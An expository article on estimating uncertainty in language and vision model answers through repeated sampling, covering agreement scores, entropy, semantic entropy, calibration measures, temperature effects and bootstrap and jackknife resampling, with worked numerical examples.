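# Repeated Sampling and Leave-One-Out Bootstrapping as Measures of Uncertainty in Language and Vision Model Answers

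## How a model produces an answer and what uncertainty about it means

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which text is likely to come next. A vision-language model does the same with an image as part of its input. Both usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore ask a question repeatedly and treat disagreement among the answers as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Each run takes time and money, so they often collect only a few answers, perhaps five or ten, and the resulting measure may be inaccurate. Resampling methods, the bootstrap and its leave-one-out relatives, estimate the error in this measure by recomputing it on altered copies of the same set of answers.

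### From tokens to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, put the vocabulary of one open model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at 131,072 tokens. At every step the network computes a raw score (a logit) for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

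$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{l_m/T}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number the user sets. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at $T = 1$ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.87, and raising $T$ to 2 reduces it to 0.51. The top token's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero, and all tokens become about equally likely at very high temperatures.

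A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which is what "temperature 0" means in practice. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9. At $T = 1$, that threshold would remove the third token from the toy vocabulary, since the first two add up to 0.91.

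The model appends the chosen token to the text and computes fresh probabilities for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text $y$ given the prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For a vision-language model, $x$ includes the image, which the network converts into a series of vectors and processes alongside the text. The rest of the process is the same as for a text-only model. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL an image with four descriptions and asked for the index of one true description.

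Many models write a reasoning trace before answering, so a program has to extract the final answer from the text. In the models that *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) tested, a delimiter marks the end of the trace. On mathematics problems, the program takes the answer from a boxed expression and checks it symbolically. For open-ended questions, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to reduce each text to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. This step matters because the same program or proof can be written in many ways, and exact matching would count one solution as several.

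### The answer distribution

A model can reach the same answer by many routes. What matters is the total probability of ending at answer $a$, whichever trace and whichever wording led there:

$$P_T(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,A(y)=a} \pi_T(y \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the extraction step and $T$ the temperature. This is the answer distribution, in the form that Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, give it.

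Suppose someone asks a small model for the capital of Australia. Half the time, its trace relies on city size, and the model then answers Sydney with probability 0.9 and Canberra with probability 0.1. The other half of the time, its trace mentions a purpose-built capital, and the model then answers Canberra with probability 0.7 and Sydney with probability 0.3. The total probability of Sydney is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for Canberra.

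Nobody can compute this sum for a real model because there are far too many possible traces. Samanta and colleagues instead follow the usual practice of running the model several times and using the share of runs that end at an answer. Each run yields one sampled answer, which is a single draw from the answer distribution.

The distribution depends on the model, its settings and the prompt. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) found that a model may be confidently wrong on one wording of a question and confidently right on another that needs the same knowledge. Temperature also affects the distribution, but more for some models than others. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the consistency of Mistral Large over three runs fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 in one study, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another, while the GPT models hardly changed.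 Mistral Large's consistency was below 1 even at temperature 0, and Liu and colleagues also note that closed models may vary at that setting. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models produced even more wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

There is a decent theoretical case for sampling at temperature 1. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under the cross-entropy loss, temperature 1 is optimal whatever the true distribution, whereas any other temperature is optimal only if that distribution is uniform or deterministic. The practical evidence is less clear. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add unrelated noise. Yet the accuracy gap between the answers its measure marks as reliable and the rest shows little trend across temperatures. The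 gap was 23.1, 16.6, 21.9 and 14.4 points at temperatures 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

Comparing sampled answers with token probabilities can be misleading, because the two may describe different distributions. According to Moslonka and colleagues, the OpenAI API and the inference program vLLM typically report probabilities computed at temperature 1, even when the user samples at another temperature.

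### Three questions about the same ten answers

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia has a 60% chance of answering Sydney and a 40% chance of answering Canberra. Its answers are therefore fairly spread out. In ten runs, it answers Sydney seven times and Canberra three times. Ten runs are too few to measure the split precisely, and here they give an estimate of 0.7 for Sydney instead of the true 0.6. Sydney is also the wrong answer, which neither the spread of the answers nor the precision of the estimate reveals.

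The decomposition in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the separation exact. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $p$ the answer's true probability under the model, and $\hat p$ its share in $n$ independent runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - c)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-c)^2$$

The first term is sampling error. For an answer named in advance, the share is an unbiased estimate of $p$, so all of its error is variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For Sydney with ten runs, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024, so the share is typically off by about 0.15. The second term is 0.6² = 0.36 and does not depend on $n$. A thousand runs would reduce the first term to 0.00024 and leave the second unchanged, so the extra runs would only give a more precise estimate of how often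 the model gives the wrong answer.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the mainstream uncertainty scores measure only the internal consistency of a model's outputs, and so cannot detect an answer that is stable and wrong. The logic seems right, but how much this matters in practice depends on how often stable answers are wrong, and measuring that requires a set of questions with known answers.

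### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can have good calibration, good discrimination, or both. It is well calibrated if its values match how often the answers are correct, so that about 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. It discriminates well if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

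Six invented answers, each to a different question, are enough to work both out:

| Question | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | no |
| 3 | 0.85 | yes |
| 4 | 0.65 | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | no |
| 6 | 0.55 | no |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. The correct answer scores higher in seven of them, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. In the other two, correct answers 3 and 4 score lower than wrong answer 2.

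The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose six answers are split into two bins of three. The upper bin has an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67, and the lower bin has an average score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.33, so the gaps are 0.23 and 0.27 and the error is 0.25. With three bins of two, the error for the same answers is 0.42. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists this sensitivity to bins as the measure's known weakness, and it is severe when there are few answers.

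Subtracting 0.25 from every score keeps the order the same, so AUROC is still 0.78, but the two-bin calibration error drops to 0.02. If every answer instead gets a score of 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of the answers are correct, but the scores give no way to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

Chen and colleagues complain that temperature and similar settings change uncertainty scores substantially, while Liu and colleagues fix their settings at 0.9, citing an earlier finding that such settings make little difference. Both may be right, because a change of temperature can raise or lower all the scores while leaving their order mostly intact.

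The shares of sampled answers are sometimes calibrated in real models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the most likely answer at temperature 1, and tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only the initial training on next-token prediction, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with further training to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step first. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by arguing that training should correct simple overconfidence. A model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, for example, could lower its training loss just by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers. Most people use instruction-tuned models, often with reasoning, so they usually can't count on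 this calibration.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Many questions have more than one right answer, unlike the examples so far. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which can fairly be answered with either "dyslexia" or "anagram". A model that alternates between them may not lack any knowledge. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question or the task aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance epistemic. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, divide aleatoric uncertainty further because the remedies differ. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification. If the question is clear but has several valid answers, such as a request to name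 a desert animal, the model doesn't need to do anything special. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to give one.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the chosen model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends replacing the distinction with a view based on decisions and their losses. Whichever terms are used, there is still a practical difference between uncertainty that calls for asking the user and uncertainty that calls for looking something up.

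Can the spread of answers tell the two apart? Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that it cannot. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution over valid answers and $p$ for the model's answer distribution. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits as

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one answer has all the probability. Here it measures the aleatoric part. $KL$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the epistemic part. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Sampling shows only $p$, which does not determine the epistemic part. For any $p$ over $K$ answers, the epistemic part is zero if the true distribution equals $p$, but at least $\log K$ if the true distribution puts all its probability on the model's least likely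 answer, since $p$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$.

In the Australian example, the answers split 60/40 and only Canberra, at 40%, is right, so the epistemic part is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Now suppose a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* answers Elsa 60% of the time and Anna 40%. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution for that question as 0.67 and 0.33, based on how often the names appear in text, which makes the epistemic part about 0.01. Such counts may not give a true distribution, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because any score computed from 0.6 and 0.4 alone must be the same for both questions.

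Entropy is a much better guide to epistemic uncertainty when a question has exactly one right answer. Tomov and colleagues also prove that high entropy then guarantees that epistemic uncertainty is large, and that low entropy means it is probably small, provided the model is accurate on average. Because the second result is only probabilistic, a model can still give the same wrong answer consistently.

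An experiment by Goloburda and colleagues supports this. They built 539 matched triplets of questions, each with one question designed to isolate missing knowledge, one with several valid answers and one that was ambiguous. They then tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, scoring each method by how well it picked out bad answers for rejection, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Every method did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which is the entropy of sampled answers after grouping by meaning, fell from 0.589 to 0.429 with several valid answers, and to 0.444 when ambiguous questions were included. The second drop is harder to interpret because a response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if it asked for clarification, so a model that consistently chose one reading was treated as confidently wrong.

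Staliūnaitė and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether the spread of answers reveals that a question is ambiguous. On the AmbigQA dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Detection from the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the answers alone are not enough. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) have a model list possible readings of the question and measure the spread of those readings, without using any answers. They argue that answers can hide ambiguity when a model makes the same guess under every reading, and exaggerate it when two wordings of the same reading get different answers. Their method takes less computation and detected ambiguous questions slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.633 against 0.609 for methods that use the answers, but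 it is still far from reliable.

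## Measuring the spread of repeated answers

### Self-consistency

The most common measure of spread, the agreement score, began as a by-product of a method for making models more accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a model a few worked examples so that it would write a reasoning trace before its answer. They then sampled many outputs for the same question, took the final answer from each (whatever followed "The answer is"), threw the traces away and let the answers vote:

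$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from run $i$, $m$ is the number of runs, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The winner is the majority answer.

In one problem used by Wang and colleagues, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. The greedy output of Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to agree on an answer more often than mistaken reasoning does. That seems reasonable for slips in arithmetic, but less so for misconceptions, which can produce the same mistake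 every time.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question and averaged the results over ten runs. Weighting each vote by the output's probability, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model's outputs had similar adjusted probabilities. Weighting by raw probability gave only 59.9%, presumably because every extra token makes an output less probable. The models are now obsolete, but later work on uncertainty still uses the unweighted count.

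Wang and colleagues also noticed that the share of outputs matching the majority answer was "highly correlated with accuracy" on GSM8K. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure, and later studies have tested this idea on many more models and tasks.

### Five measures of spread

Suppose we ask a vision-language model how many birds are in a photograph, and in ten runs it answers "7" seven times, "8" twice and "6" once. Several statistics can measure how much these answers differ.

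| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.802 nats |
| Gap between first and second answer | 0.70 − 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Pair agreement | (21 + 1)/45 | 0.489 |
| Standard deviation | √(2.90/9) | 0.568 birds |

The agreement score depends only on the majority answer, so it would still be 0.70 if the other three runs had all given different answers. Entropy uses the whole set of shares. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th distinct answer, then

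$$\hat H = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 when all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.303, when all ten differ. Since $e^{0.802}$ is about 2.2, the bird answers are about as spread out as an even split among 2.2 distinct answers. The result is a plug-in estimate, which uses observed shares in place of true probabilities and tends to be too low when there are few samples.

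The gap between the most common and second most common answers shows how close the vote was. When the gap is near zero, a few more runs could easily change the majority answer. The agreement score alone can't show this.

Pair agreement is the share of distinct pairs of answers that match. Ten answers form 45 pairs. Both answers are 7 in 21 of these pairs and 8 in one, so pair agreement is 22/45, or about 0.49. If the runs are independent, this is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two fresh runs would agree. Including comparisons of each answer with itself would give 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, which is too high an estimate. Pairs can also be scored by how similar the answers are. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) averaged Rouge-L, a word-overlap score, over all distinct pairs as one of their baselines in *Semantic Uncertainty*.

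When the answers are numbers, we can also measure how far apart they are. The mean of the ten answers is 7.1, and their squared distances from it add up to 2.90. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.568, which describes how far a single answer typically falls from the mean. The error in the mean is smaller because the mean averages ten answers.

Suppose the model had answered 60 in the run where it answered 6. The first four measures would stay the same, because they depend only on whether answers match. The mean would rise to 12.5 and the standard deviation to 16.7. Users often want that sensitivity for a count or a price, though one misread digit can then dominate the result. For a year of birth or a multiple-choice letter, it usually makes more sense to check only whether the answers match.

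### Which measure works best as a confidence score

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three of these measures as estimates of the chance that the majority answer is right. They used the agreement score and the gap as they stand, and rescaled entropy so that 1 means unanimous:

$$1 - \frac{\hat H}{\ln K}$$

where $K$ is the number of distinct answers that came up. For the birds this gives 1 − 0.802/1.099 = 0.27, much lower than the agreement score of 0.70.

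Lyu and colleagues show why the choice of measure could matter with two invented patterns over ten possible answers. The top answer has 50% in both, so agreement is 0.50 for each. In the first pattern, the runner-up has 49% and the other eight answers share the last 1%. In the second, the remaining nine answers split the rest evenly. The gap is 0.01 for the first and 0.44 for the second, so by that measure the second is far more certain. Rescaled entropy gives the reverse order, with 0.67 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The order reverses because certainty is defined differently in each measure. When a model's answers are split almost evenly between two options, rescaled entropy is higher because nearly everything else is ruled out, but the gap is small because there is no clear favourite.

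Rescaling can also lower the score, indicating less confidence, when the answers become less varied. If the single 6 in the bird example had been a third 8, the raw entropy would fall from 0.802 to 0.611, as it should. But the rescaled score would fall from 0.27 to 0.12, because the divisor would shrink from ln 3 to ln 2.

Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine datasets of reasoning problems, sampling 40 answers per question at temperature 0.4. They scored each measure by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The table gives averages over datasets and prompting styles. "Instruct" marks instruction-tuned models, and "RLHF" marks one also trained on human preferences.

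| Model | Agreement | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.241 | 0.235 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.204 | 0.222 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 |
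| Olmo-7B Instruct | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| Olmo-7B Instruct, RLHF | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 |

Agreement had the best Brier score for seven of the eleven models. The measures differ by at most 0.038 for any one model, whereas scores across models range from 0.114 to 0.268. Stating a confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives a score of exactly 0.25, and no measure did better than that for the last model in the table.

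Lyu and colleagues recommend agreement for models without RLHF, and entropy or the gap for models with it. They admit that the evidence on RLHF rests largely on a single pair of models. Their results may simply be due to RLHF making a model's answers more uniform without improving their accuracy as much, which would make agreement too high. The gap can never exceed the agreement score, and rescaled entropy is usually lower too, so both would correct some of the overconfidence just by being smaller. If that's right, a user with some labelled questions could do about as well by rescaling the agreement score.

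Lyu and colleagues varied the number of samples from GPT-3.5-turbo on four datasets. More samples helped on three of them, but the Brier score usually levelled off after 15 to 20 samples.

### Grouping free text by meaning

All of these measures except the standard deviation need a rule for when two answers match. That's easy for bird counts. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In free text, a model can word the same answer in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, the same as for "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same probabilities. Treating the first two as one answer gives 0.33.

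Their solution, semantic entropy, has three steps. The first is to sample several answers. The second is to put answers with the same meaning into one group, and the third is to compute the entropy of the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

where $c$ is a group and $s$ is a text in it. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They put the question in front of each answer, since "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. When they checked 300 generations by hand, the grouping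 was 92.7% accurate on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage.

The group probabilities can come from the model's token probabilities, but many commercial services don't provide these. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore also tested a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group, and it performed about as well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two versions track each other closely. In the bird example, the discrete version gives the same 0.802 as before, as long as the grouping recovers the three counts.

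Grouping answers makes entropy better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The number of groups is also informative by itself. With ten samples per TriviaQA question, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 groups when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of groups had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.83 of semantic entropy, but the difference was larger on CoQA (0.66 against 0.77).

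Long answers need another step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions.

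### How grouping errors change the score

A mistake in grouping the answers changes the measured spread, even though the answers themselves stay the same. Suppose the ten bird answers are full sentences, and two of the seven that say "seven" add that the birds are gulls. If the program puts those two in a separate group, the group sizes are 5, 2, 2 and 1. Agreement drops from 0.70 to 0.50, and entropy rises from 0.802 to 1.221. If the program instead merges the "seven" and "eight" answers, agreement rises to 0.90 and entropy falls to 0.325.

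Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case in which several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented details about its region or history. A short answer doesn't entail the extra claims in a longer one, so the program put the answers in separate groups, and entropy was nearly at its maximum. The entailment test was correct by its own definition, but that definition is stricter than agreement on the capital. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample before grouping.

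How strict the test should be depends on what the user wants to know. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar failure for a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave only 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. Semantic entropy flagged the answer as unreliable, although both are correct for most purposes. A historian trying to establish the exact day might reasonably want those answers counted as different.

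Even the input format can cause false splits. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that a template with "Question:" and "Answer:" labels made an entailment model fail to match nearly identical answers, because the format was unlike its training data. Kuhn and colleagues argued that the comparison has to include the question, but users should test a new format on real answers first.

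The opposite error occurs with computer code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), an entailment model put all the sampled programs into a single group for more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts. The resulting scores hardly varied, so they were barely better than chance at identifying correct code. Grouping programs by what they do produced far more varied groups and, with the same formulas, better scores.

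Grouping answers has another problem that better classifiers won't entirely solve. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that grouping assumes that two answers either mean the same thing or don't, and that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Vague answers can violate the second assumption. A classifier might match "about seven" with both "seven" and "seven or eight", but not match those two with each other. A program that checks only the first member of each group then puts all three together if "about seven" comes first, but makes two groups if "seven" comes first, so the entropy depends on the order of the samples. Pair agreement avoids this problem because it only needs a judgement on each pair.

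McCabe and colleagues note that false splits raise the entropy estimate, whereas having few samples lowers it. The two errors may partly cancel, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

### Temperature changes what the samples measure

Since each temperature has its own answer distribution, measures of spread taken at different temperatures aren't directly comparable. The effect is easiest to see for a single token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, the softmax formula gives it the following probability at temperature $T$:

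$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_m p_m^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes them to about 0.77 and 0.23 and reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.54 nats. Two studies that used these different temperatures could therefore report agreement scores of 0.70 and 0.77 for the same model and question, even with unlimited samples.

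The formula doesn't apply directly to whole answers, because temperature also acts on every token of the trace. Lowering the temperature can even reduce agreement. In the earlier Australian example, two equally likely traces led to Sydney with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, for an overall probability of 0.60. Suppose a single two-way token choice decides the trace and another decides the answer. At temperature 0.5, the traces stay at 50/50, but the probabilities of Sydney become 0.99 and 0.16, so the overall probability falls to 0.57.

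Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that work on repeated sampling usually tacitly assumes that the answer distribution at the chosen temperature equals the model's degrees of belief. Nothing guarantees this, since the randomness comes from decoding rather than from ignorance about the world. They tested one consequence of the assumption on two-step questions. Answering the whole question requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step when the model is given the answer to the first. With 16 samples at temperature 0.5, a Qwen reasoning model broke this rule on 31% of questions. Either its beliefs are inconsistent or sampling doesn't reflect them, though some of the violations may be noise from having only 16 samples.

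A more practical approach is to choose the temperature that best separates right answers from wrong ones, but studies disagree about the best choice. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, which they explained as a compromise because higher temperatures produce more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found their method fairly insensitive to such details. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions generally had all their answers in a single group, but AUROC didn't consistently improve.

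In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature for each model on questions with known answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy was 0.569 at temperature 1, 0.666 at temperature 0.5 and 0.780 at the fitted temperature. The difference was much smaller on TriviaQA, where the AUROC was 0.834 at temperature 0.5 and 0.853 at the fitted temperature. They also compared seven ways of turning groups of answers into confidence scores, and concluded that the choice among them mattered less than the calibration method.

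Fitting a temperature requires labelled questions similar to the ones the model will face. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) proposed avoiding this requirement by using a different temperature for each sample. With five samples, they used 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. This set is not random, despite the method's name, because they drew five values without replacement from a grid of five.

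Cecere and colleagues tested mixed temperatures on four models, four datasets and five uncertainty methods, and compared them with the best fixed temperature for each combination, chosen in hindsight. On average, the AUROC with mixed temperatures was 3.77% below that ideal. The shortfall was 5.34% for a single temperature that had done well on other models and datasets, and 5.85% for a random fixed temperature. Mixing beat the temperature chosen from other models and datasets in 63% of cases, so it's a sensible default but not reliably better. They report statistical parity with the ideal temperature, which slightly overstates the result. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, for example, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.753 with mixed temperatures and 0.814 with the ideal one. But the ideal is an unfair standard, since nobody can choose a temperature by looking at the test results.

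Mixing temperatures makes the score harder to interpret. The five answers come from five different distributions, so each answer's share estimates its average probability across the five. In the two-way token choice, the more likely token has an average probability of 0.84, about what a fixed temperature of 0.51 would give. Mixing temperatures also violates the simplest resampling methods' assumption that all the answers are drawn from the same distribution.

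## The bootstrap and leave-one-out resampling

In the ten bird answers (seven 7s, two 8s and one 6), the share of 7s is 0.70 and the mean is 7.1, but ten more runs would probably give different figures. Repeating the whole experiment a few hundred times would show how much the figures vary, but it would take thousands of runs. Resampling uses the ten answers already collected to estimate this variation.

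The jackknife is the older of the two main methods. Maurice Quenouille published the idea in 1949 and developed it in 1956 as a way to reduce bias. In 1958 John Tukey extended it to standard errors and named it after the pocket knife, a rough tool that can do many jobs, though a better tool exists for each. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 in *Bootstrap Methods: Another Look at the Jackknife*.

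### The bootstrap step by step

The bootstrap treats the observed answers as if they were the model's whole answer distribution, and then simulates the experiment with a computer instead of the model:

1. Run the model $n$ times on the question at fixed settings, and store the answers.
2. Draw $n$ answers at random from the stored ones, putting each back before drawing the next. Some answers will come up more than once and others not at all.
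3. Compute the statistic on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say $B$ times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the $B$ values as the standard error.

If $\hat\theta^{*b}$ is the value from resample $b$ and $\bar\theta^*$ is the average of all $B$ values, the standard error is

$$\widehat{SE}_{boot} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat\theta^{*b}-\bar\theta^*\right)^2}$$

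One resample of the bird answers might contain six 7s, three 8s and one 6. Its share of 7s is 0.60, its mean is 7.2 and its entropy is 0.898, compared with 0.70, 7.1 and 0.802 in the original ten answers. Over many resamples, the standard deviation is 0.145 for the share of 7s and 0.170 for the mean.

The same $B$ values also give a 95% percentile interval, which runs from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile. The interval for the mean is 6.8 to 7.4, and the interval for the share of 7s is 0.4 to 1.0. A share of 1.0 can't be right, since the model has already given other answers three times. The interval reaches 1.0 because about 2.8% of resamples consist entirely of 7s, just over the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the top. Percentile intervals are often this crude with ten answers.

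Estimating a standard error takes fairly few resamples. With $B$ resamples, its simulation error is roughly $1/\sqrt{2B}$ of its size, or about 10% for 50 resamples and 2% for 1,000. Efron and Robert Tibshirani recommend 50 to 200 in their textbook. A percentile interval needs more because its ends depend on the few most extreme resamples, and with 200 resamples only five fall in each 2.5% tail. The bird answers need no simulation. Ten draws from three distinct answers can produce only 66 sets of counts, so a short program can list them all with their probabilities. The bootstrap figures for this example come from that exact calculation.

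The agreement score differs slightly from the share answering 7 because the program finds the majority answer again in each resample. The score therefore counts 8s when 8 wins, and it is unreliable when the vote is close to a tie. For free text, the program also needs to group the answers in each resample by meaning. It can usually reuse the group labels from the original answers instead of running the entailment model again, but the standard error then leaves out any error in the grouping.

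### The jackknife

The jackknife involves no random draws. It deletes each answer in turn and recomputes the statistic on the remaining $n-1$, which gives $n$ values. If $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ is the value without answer $i$, and $\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}$ is the average of these values, then

$$\widehat{SE}_{jack} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\theta_{(i)}-\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}\right)^2}$$

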